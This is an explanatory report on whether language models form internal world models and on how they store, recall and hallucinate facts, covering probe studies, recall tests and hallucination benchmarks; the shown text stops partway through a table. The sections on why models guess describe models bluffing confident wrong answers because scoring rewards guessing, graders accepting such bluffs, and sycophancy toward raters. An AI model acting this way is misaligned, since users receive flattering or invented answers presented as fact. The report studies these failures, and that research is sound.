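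Li and colleagues then changed the internal board that the probe had found. In one example, where square E6 held a white disc, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black, made the same change in each later layer, and let the model finish its prediction. If the model uses this internal board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6. They counted an error for each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included. The model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

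Editing the activations provides stronger evidence than the probe does. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could in principle compute the position from activations that merely preserve the moves. Even if the activations do encode the position, the model might never use it. The edits address both doubts, because they changed the model's predictions in the way the altered board required. Copying is also an unlikely explanation, since no training game contained the impossible boards.

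### Places and dates in general text

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for similar internal representations in Meta's Llama 2 models, which were trained on general text. They fed in about 187,000 names of places, historical figures, creative works and news headlines, and recorded the models' activations. They then fitted linear probes to these activations to predict the latitude and longitude of each place and the date of everything else, and tested the probes on names not used in the fitting.

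The table gives the probe's R² on those names for the smallest and largest models. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time.

| Names, and what the probe predicted | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide: location | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States: location | 0.799 | 0.864 |
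| Places in New York City: location | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures: year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books: release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines: publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The larger model did better on every list, which supports the view that text contains enough information. But both models did far worse on New York's schools, bridges and housing projects. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected this, because most of those places are obscure. The larger model's relative improvement was also greatest on the New York list, and they suggest that a large enough model could form a detailed map of a single city.

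A probe can make a model look better informed than it is. If the activations for "Lyon" record only that it is in France, the probe can learn where France is and place every French town in the middle of it. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without any places from one country, then used them to locate places there. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. For the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out, still far better than the 50% expected by chance. The probes generally put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

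Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that respond to time or place. Holding one time neuron at different values changed the decade the smallest model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. This shows that the model can use the information, but the test was much smaller than the one with 2,000 altered boards in Othello. They only conjecture that such representations are part of a fuller model of cause and effect.

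### A street map with impossible streets

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it sounds. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an invented version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

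The main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "NW". One model learned from the shortest routes between points. Another learned from the shortest routes after the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from routes that wandered at random. Nearly 100% of the next turns each model predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible.

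Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models recognized when two routes had reached the same place. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns should be possible from there. A perfect model scores 1 on this test, but these models scored between 0.05 and 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-wandering model. It had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To see whether occasional errors alone could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

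The weakness showed up in practice when detours were forced by replacing some turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The random-wandering model still completed about half its routes with 75% of turns replaced.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the random-wandering model and found an accurate map inside it. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to "teleport" the taxi to an intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that led from there to the destination. It chose that turn 8% of the time when the edit was for a randomly chosen intersection, and never without an edit.

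Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model goes wrong because it sometimes loses track of where it is on a good map. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. The signal for the current position gets weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% in one of the tests. When they strengthened the correct signal, the share of test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

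This is a good rebuttal for one of the three models, but the figures Beckmann and colleagues report for the other two, in the last column below, support the original criticism.

| Training routes | Amount of training text | Same-place score | Valid routes with 1% of turns replaced | Intersections identifiable inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million tokens | 0.10 | 66% | 12.7% |
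| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.7 billion tokens | 0.05 | 64% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 4.7 billion tokens | 0.50 | 99% or more | 99.6% |

Even for the random-wandering model, the rebuttal concerns only what the model contains. A driver with an excellent map can still take a wrong turn after losing track of the current street. Finding a faithful representation inside a model is therefore not enough to show that its outputs will be accurate. One also has to check that the model uses that representation reliably in unfamiliar situations.

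Making the model bigger did not solve the problem here. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that adding layers helped substantially on the taxi task, while making each layer wider hardly helped. It tested only route lengths covered in training, so that poor long-range planning would not count as an error in the map. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison on random walks, a narrow model with 88 million parameters completed 77.5% of its detour routes, compared with 63.1% for the original model with 1.5 billion parameters.

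### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravitation that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them.

They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written out as sequences of coordinates. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then gave it a little further training on a different task, which was to output the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law this is

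F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A model that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples, but this one's forces were poor even after it had seen 1% of the true values for our own solar system.

The researchers trained the model on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The software found a different wrong formula in each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

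The comparison is somewhat harsh. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a far heavier star, so the orbits gave the model very little information about a planet's mass, while the comparison program received the mass directly. But this doesn't explain the formulas that leave out distance, since the model had the coordinates. It could predict the next position extremely well without computing a force, so nothing in its training rewarded it for learning one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, treats the cause of the failure as still unclear. Neural networks can recover the law, as Lemos and colleagues showed in 2023 using orbital data and a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

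Othello models show a milder form of the same problem. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The models had recovered as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections offering the same legal turns had similar representations in the taxi model. They think this helps the model, because a taxi that confuses two such intersections can still make a legal turn. However, it is less helpful to someone who needs to know which intersection the taxi is at.

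### Concepts that depend on the senses

People learn what a rose smells like by smelling one, and they rarely describe the smell in much detail. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this leaves a gap in what models learn. They compared models with people on about 4,442 concepts, using two published collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. The ratings cover sensory features, such as how strongly people experience a thing by smell; motor features, which concern actions with parts of the body; and features that involve neither.

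Comparing concepts on one rating at a time can mislead. In an example from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, pasta and roses may get similar ratings for smell, though pasta is closer to noodles in appearance and taste. The researchers therefore also compared how concepts resembled each other across several features at once. Models were most like people on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less like them on sensory features, and only minimally like them on motor features.

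GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, were closer to people than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text alone. The models also differ in other ways, such as size, so the comparison cannot prove that images made the difference. But the improvement appeared on features related to vision, where one would expect images to matter. All four models date from 2023 or earlier.

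These ratings measure how closely models match human judgement, which is only indirectly related to accuracy. A model might rate "scissors" differently from people and still explain correctly how to use them. The study is better evidence about what text leaves out than about how often models make false statements.

### When text is enough

Text can teach a model about some part of the world if it records that part densely and if getting it wrong makes the model worse at its training task. The taxi experiment shows why cost matters as well as quantity. A model that learns only shortest routes loses nothing by being wrong about a side street that those routes never use. In random wandering, the taxi might turn into that street next, so the same mistake makes the prediction worse. The routes with altered street lengths supplied 14 times as much text as the plain shortest routes, and to a larger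 model, yet the same-place score was no better. (Random wandering supplied the most text of all, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the two explanations.)

The orbit model was trained on 20 billion tokens about the movement of planets, but its training did not penalize errors about force. With New York's minor landmarks, the difficulty is that few sentences in the training text would expose a model's mistake about where one is. More text or a larger model may help with the landmarks, but developers would probably have to change what they train the orbit model to do to teach it about force. They already do this for programming by rewarding models for code that passes its tests, so code that looks right but fails them earns no reward.

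A model can learn about many familiar subjects from general text. Travel guides, news reports and histories all mention where Lyon is in relation to Paris, and a model that placed Lyon north of Paris would predict many of those sentences badly. Few texts mention which staircase in a Lyon metro station is closest to a particular school, so a model is much less likely to learn that. How often people write down that kind of detail is therefore a better guide to whether the model needs a map than how well it describes Lyon.

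Current models still have trouble keeping track of a changing situation in text. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a benchmark from the evaluation company Patronus AI, language models predict the next state of a simulated environment, and none solves even half of the tasks. *GlobeBench* acknowledges that how to measure this ability well is poorly understood, so the exact scores deserve caution. Still, a model that needs to know what a command did to a file system, for example, would do better to read the actual result than to act on its own prediction.

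## How much models know unaided, and whether they admit what they do not know

A model can get a fact wrong even when the fact appears in its training text. It may not have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but fail to recall it when asked. In either case the model could decline to answer, and how often it does so is separate from how much it has stored. An accuracy score alone does not distinguish these problems, though each needs a different remedy.

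### Facts that models store but cannot produce

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test designed to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. The researchers ran it on 13 models from Google and OpenAI, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to train on it, so an article shows roughly how a fact appeared in a model's training data.

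One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and let it continue. In a second version, they ended the passage with a question asking for the bassist's name. The passages were typically about 100 words long and never contained the answer.

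The recall test consisted of four questions, asked without the passage. Two asked for the bassist, and two did the reverse, naming the bassist and asking for what came first in the article. In each pair, one question stayed close to the article's wording and the other used an ordinary user's words.

Each model answered every question eight times. A fact counted as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of the two passage tests. It counted as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four recall questions. The researchers asked the recall questions with and without "thinking", the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. They left thinking out of the passage tests because a model might use it to work out a fact it had not stored. They then used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles.

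| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of these facts without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and the share was larger in stronger models.

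Larger models mainly improved by storing more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures became more common as the models grew, peaking at 33% with thinking and 40% without. Some increase is unsurprising, because a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored.

The definitions also explain part of the gap between encoding and recall. A model needs to pass one test out of two for encoding, but four out of four for knowledge. If it had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would appear to encode 99% of facts but know only 66%, even though all the tests were equally hard. Real results aren't independent, and a gap remains even when fewer questions are considered together. GPT-5, for example, failed the forward questions on about 17% of the facts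 it had encoded. But "a quarter to a third" is the share of facts that a model cannot produce reliably in every form, so a user who asks one question would see fewer failures.

Differences in wording had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical comparisons. The popularity of the article mattered far more. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% from the most viewed pages and 63.3% from the least viewed. In the newest models, at least for Wikipedia, most errors on rare facts happen because the model fails to recall facts it has encoded. Earlier researchers usually attributed such errors to a lack of storage capacity.

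Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question ran the same way as the article, and 74% when it ran in reverse. When Calderon and colleagues offered the answer among four choices, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. This suggests that the models had learned the link in both directions and could recognise the answer, but often failed to generate it.

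Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It helped most where recall was weakest, adding 20.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. Thinking also made reasoning models' answers more consistent, which counts against the explanation that it helps by varying the answers so that one is more likely to be right. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps a model reach what it already stores. This is useful because 10–20% of the facts were accessible only through thinking, but thinking takes extra compute, and a model can't easily tell in advance which questions need it.

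The passage tests suggest that sources may help models recall facts they have already stored, as well as supply facts they lack. When given a hundred words from the right article, models often produced a fact that they had not produced from the question alone, even though the words did not include the answer. If other documents have the same effect, supplied text could keep improving accuracy even after models have stored nearly everything in it.

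### What the Wikipedia figures leave out

The 95–98% figure applies to facts from Wikipedia, which are unusually easy for models to store. Developers value Wikipedia as training text, and other websites repeat much of it. Even the least viewed fifth of its pages cover subjects that someone thought worth an encyclopedia article.

The researchers narrowed the range further by excluding facts that change over time and those with more than one right answer. They also dropped a fact if any of its questions failed a check against Google Search, which left about 2,200 of 5,000 candidates. These filters produced clear questions with answers they could mark, but removed many of the facts that people have to look up at work. A model that has stored the founding members of the band Love and Money may still not have stored which valve fits a discontinued pump. Calderon and colleagues say that their findings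 may not carry over to other collections of text.

WikiProfile also excludes facts that a user must assemble from several others and answers that were only partly right. It therefore gives good evidence that storage is no longer the main obstacle for encyclopedic facts, but much weaker evidence about specialist knowledge.

### Knowing more and guessing less

AA-Omniscience is a better test of specialist knowledge. Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. They used a program to write questions from authoritative sources about facts that only an expert would know, then tried them on existing models to make sure they were hard. The low scores are therefore partly due to the design and can't be used to estimate how often models err on everyday questions. Models answer without search or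 documents and are instructed that declining is better than being wrong.

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the original with version 1.1. The table shows three of the leading models on 1 November 2026. The figures that have no qualifier are the ones Artificial Analysis published, and the others follow from its definitions.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
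|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | about 69% | 46 | about 22 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | about 59% | 11% | 54 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | under 50% | 4% | no higher than 46 | 4 or fewer |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%. Its net score, the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, was 46, so it answered about 22 in every 100 questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, but it was not among the top three for net score, where third place was 46, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

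Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, but it also guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gave about nine more right answers per 100 questions and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.1 may be better for someone who will check every answer anyway.

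The launch results showed the same split. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but had the best net score, 4.8, because it guessed less. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. Broader ability was also a poor guide to net score, since some models that did well on Artificial Analysis's general index, which covers reasoning and coding, guessed so much that their net scores were low.

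A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, and its net score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The most cautious of those models still attempted 42% of the questions, but anyone choosing a model by its hallucination rate should also look at how many questions it answers correctly.

Scores from the two versions of the test are not comparable. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it without having got worse. For example, a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right has an accuracy of 60%. If the testers delete 200 questions that it and nearly every other model can answer, it gets 400 of 800 right, or 50%. The best accuracy has clearly risen since 2025, from 39% to 68%, even though the questions became harder, but the 29-point difference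 doesn't measure how fast models improved.

Memorising test questions doesn't seem to explain the scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some questions and keeps others private. If models had trained on the published questions, they should do better on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average difference in net score between the two sets was 0.2 points, and the published questions were slightly harder, if anything.

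### Why rare facts produce errors

Some facts appear so rarely in the training text that a model has little or no chance of storing them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how many errors such facts should cause in a pretrained model. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what someone ate for lunch.

Suppose the training text contains ten notes about lunches: four about Anna's, three about Ben's, and one each about Carla's, Dev's and Ella's.

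1. Estimate how much the text leaves out. If someone removes one of the ten notes at random, the chance that the other nine don't mention the same lunch is 3 in 10, because that happens only with Carla's, Dev's and Ella's. The removed note stands in for the next one that somebody will write. About 30% of new notes should therefore report a lunch that the training text never mentions.
2. Apply this to the model. Pretraining pushes a model to generate each kind of text about as often as people write it. If it only repeated the five lunches it had seen, it would produce them too often. So about 30% of the notes it generates should report lunches that were not in its training text.
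3. Work out how many of those are true. With 100 dishes, 100 restaurants and 100 possible reasons, there are a million notes one could write about Farid's lunch on Tuesday, and only one of them is right. The model has no evidence for picking that one, so nearly all its new notes are false.

The model's hallucination rate on lunches should therefore be close to 30%, the share of notes whose fact appears exactly once. In this calculation, the hallucination rate is the share of generated notes that are false. Kalai and Vempala's simplest formula makes allowances for chance and for imperfect training:

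hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The formula holds for at least 99% of training sets, given some assumptions about how the facts are distributed. Ten notes are too few for it to say anything, since 7/√10 is more than 2. With a million notes, of which 300,000 report a lunch that appears only once, the last term shrinks to 0.007. The term before it is about 300/1,000,000, or 0.0003. A perfectly calibrated model must then have a hallucination rate of at least 0.3 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 29%.

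In this formula, a model is calibrated if it generates each piece of information about as often as that information occurs in real text, whatever confidence it states. Training a model to respond "I don't know" about strangers' lunches makes it less calibrated but also less likely to produce falsehoods. If miscalibration in the example rose to 0.25, the minimum would fall to about 4%. Kalai and Vempala therefore see their result as a reason for developers to train models further after pretraining.

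The result also does not explain errors about facts that appear many times. Authors, libraries and other writers repeat the titles of books and articles, for example, yet models have often invented titles. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They suggest in their 2026 paper that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. WikiProfile points to another possible cause: a model may have stored a title but be unable to retrieve it. Better training could in principle reduce both kinds of error, whereas a model could not work out from the text what Farid had for lunch.

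Kalai and Vempala doubt that one-off facts will disappear as the training text grows to cover the whole web. Developers remove duplicate documents, which leaves more facts appearing only once. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once also stays roughly constant as the collection grows. New documents repeat some old facts but also add new ones, such as the details in the minutes of a public meeting.

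The formula is still a simplification, since it assumes that each document contains at most one fact, nobody asks the model a question, and "I don't know" is not an option. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to cover questions and abstentions. They say that experiments by Miao and Kearns (2025) largely confirmed the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

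*Innovation*, a follow-up from May 2026, points out that the version of Kalai and Vempala's bound with fewer assumptions subtracts an amount that grows with the number of training documents. Past a certain number of documents, the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to zero. *Innovation* offers new lower bounds alongside the originals. None of this gives a model evidence about Farid's lunch, but it is a reason not to use the formula to calculate a real model's error rate.

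Xu and colleagues made a stronger claim than Kalai and Vempala. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes their 2024 proof (separate from the study of sensory concepts) that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. In that proof, hallucination means any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer. That would seem to include "I don't know", so the result is much less worrying for a user who would accept an honest refusal. Kalai and colleagues' example of a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise declines shows that false statements, at least, are avoidable.

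### Why models guess

Models seldom abstain, even though they seem to have some signal of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In OpenAI's own 2023 tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after further training. Both results are old, but they suggest that later training can weaken a useful signal.

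In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of admitting ignorance in large part because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

Suppose a test asks for the unpublished birthdays of 1,000 people. A model that guesses a date for each will get about three right and 997 wrong. A model that declines every question makes no false statements, but a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy puts the guessing model ahead, 0.3% to 0%.

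Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its guidelines may still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains made-up facts. Several of the tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept a confident bluff. Developers use the scores to choose training data, designs and methods, so a change that makes a model more honest about what it doesn't know can appear to make it worse.

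In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues demonstrate the effect on four models, using the SimpleQA questions. They had each model answer every question twice, then asked it whether its two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the model gave the first one. If not, it declined to answer. The table gives the results per 100 questions when the instructions did not mention scoring. The number of wrong answers is calculated by subtracting the net score from the accuracy.

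| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from the fourth. It also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it in all four cases.

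Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, as some national exams do. They call this an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and hold back otherwise. With the scoring stated, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. When there was no penalty, the model used the check to choose the better of its two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two points.

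The models responded when told the penalty for wrong answers. At one point per wrong answer, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 once the question stated the penalty, even without the check. But the models responded far too little to larger penalties. At 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

These experiments show what a leaderboard rewards, but they do not show how much hallucination comes from developers pursuing accuracy scores, because Kalai and colleagues did not compare matching models trained under different scoring rules. Sycophancy may also contribute. *The System Hallucination Scale* notes that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, and changing the leaderboards would not remove that pressure.

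Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model could learn to withhold uncertain answers when the prompt states a penalty and keep guessing in every other conversation. Tests that penalise errors without stating the scoring would be better at catching this.

Some of the incentives have already changed. AA-Omniscience subtracts points for wrong answers, and Anthropic used a net score in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% shows that a developer can now build a model that rarely guesses on hard questions when the instructions discourage it. The score doesn't show whether new scoring rules caused this, and Argon's lower accuracy suggests that its caution may have led it to answer fewer questions correctly. Tests of selective answering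 are needed to determine whether a model abstains well enough for people to stop checking its answers.

### What past text cannot supply

An abstention spares the user a false statement but doesn't provide the missing fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size, because some questions have no answer that it could find. Many others do have answers, but not in any text that a developer could have trained on:

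- Events after training. A model whose training text ends in June cannot have read about a court ruling in July. It needs a search tool, or someone has to give it the ruling.
- Private records. A patient's test results and a company's unpaid invoices exist in writing, but a developer normally has no access to them. The model needs permission to read the records themselves.
- Local conditions. General text may explain how ice forms on a road, but whether there is ice on a particular bridge this morning depends on a sensor or on someone who has looked.
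- Things nobody wrote down. These include what two people agreed over lunch and what a user has in mind. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question about phones that a model answers for mobile phones when the user meant landlines. The model can only find out by asking.

Closed-book tests largely leave out questions about changing or private information. WikiProfile excludes facts that change over time. In the original AA-Omniscience, released in 2025, fewer than 2% of the questions concerned information that first became available that year, and all the sources were published. A model could therefore answer every question on both tests correctly and still need outside help with today's prices or a customer's account. Larger models have no knowledge advantage on such questions, and training can at most teach a model to recognise that it doesn't have the answer.

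## What supplied sources do to accuracy

A search tool can give a model access to last week's court ruling, but the model still has to find the ruling, read it correctly and use it in the answer. Sources greatly improve accuracy on some questions, add nothing on others, and occasionally make the answer worse. The effect depends on what the model learned in training, what the source contains, and which one the model relies on when they conflict.

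### From question to citation

Retrieval means finding passages in a collection or on the web and placing them in the model's input. Suppose a foot passenger asks an assistant how heavy a suitcase she can take on a ferry. To answer, a typical system goes through six steps and can make a different mistake at each one.

1. Query. The model turns the question into search terms. If it searches for "ferry luggage allowance" and leaves out that she has no car, the results may cover only drivers.
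2. Search. Software compares the query with the passages in an index. Many systems turn both into vectors, q and d, and rank the passages by cosine similarity, q · d / (|q| |d|), which is close to 1 when the two are about the same thing. Last year's allowance can score as high as this year's, because the measure responds to topic and not to truth.
3. Selection. The system keeps a few passages and drops the rest. It may keep the paragraph on suitcases and lose the footnote about summer sailings.
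4. Reading. The model may take the figure from the wrong row of a table.
5. Answer. The model combines the passages with what it stored in training. It may ignore the page and give an allowance it remembers, or fill a gap with a plausible guess.
6. Citation. The model adds a link. The link may lead nowhere, or to a real page that doesn't mention suitcases, even if the figure is right.

Small error rates add up over a chain like this. If each of the six steps independently went right 97% of the time, all six would go right only 83% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can search again after a poor result, but hard questions also take several searches. A test that marks only the final answer can't show which step failed, so it helps to test searching, reading and citing separately.

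### Four scores from four sets of questions

In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025), Google researchers built tests that scored 15 models on questions answered from memory, questions answered with a search tool, long answers based on a supplied document, and questions about an image. The table shows what percentage of responses passed for four of these models.

| Model | Closed-book | With search | Faithful to a document | About an image |
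|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |

The second column is higher than the first by 7 points for Gemini 3 Pro, less than 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43 for Claude. These gaps don't measure how much search helps each model, because the two columns come from different sets of questions, and the researchers made each set hard in a different way.

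The closed-book set has 2,104 questions about facts such as the boiling point of triphosgene or the home town of the singer Kevin Abstract. Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many people had asked, picked the least common topics, and required that Wikipedia contain the answer. They then dropped every question that any of five openly available models answered correctly without search.

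Most of the 1,884 questions in the search set require combining several facts, such as adding the birth years of three boxers at the 1960 Olympics. The researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. For one group of questions, they also removed those that Gemini answered correctly with search. Because of this filtering, a seven-point gap between a model's two scores doesn't show how much search improves its accuracy, which could be by five points or fifty.

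Measuring how much search helps requires asking the same questions with and without it. Cheng and colleagues mention one such comparison, made while they were building the search set. The questions replaced names with descriptions, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon. The Gemini models of the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it.

On simpler questions, the gain can be much larger. In 2026 experiments by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly without sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has reached 95.1% with reasoning and web search. The two runs may have differed in other settings, so the 46-point difference is only a rough estimate of what search added. The score can't rise much further, because about 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong.

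The third column of the table measures how faithfully a model answers from a supplied document. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use nothing else. A response fails if any claim in it lacks support in the document, or if it is too vague to be useful. Gemini 3 Pro had far more factual knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored five points lower on this test, so greater knowledge did not make it more faithful to the document.

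These faithfulness scores are rough. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judged the responses, and the researchers compared their judgments with people's on 320 responses. The published figures imply that people accepted 79% of the responses, Gemini 77% and GPT-5 only 64%. Gemini also accepted about half of the 68 responses that people rejected. A difference of a few points between two models could therefore be due to judging errors.

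Images produced the lowest scores. To pass, a response must cover the essential facts without contradicting the image, common knowledge or a set of human-written notes. One response correctly described a mural of the letters A to I, in which the yellow H and I spell "HI". It failed because it said the artist's name was in white on the mural, when it was in black below the mural. The image contained the right answer, so the model needed to read the image more accurately, not consult another source. Other questions in the set require knowledge that the image does not contain, such as the year a locomotive entered service.

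### What search changes in longer answers

People often ask a model for several paragraphs and may then ask follow-up questions. HalluHard tests this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions from a second language model playing the user. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and a judging system looks up the source and reads its full text where it can.

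A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference is wrong or the source doesn't support it. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail, so the figures aren't comparable with those from AA-Omniscience. For programming, it is the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or installation command. Fan and colleagues ran two models with and without web search.

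| Hallucination rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
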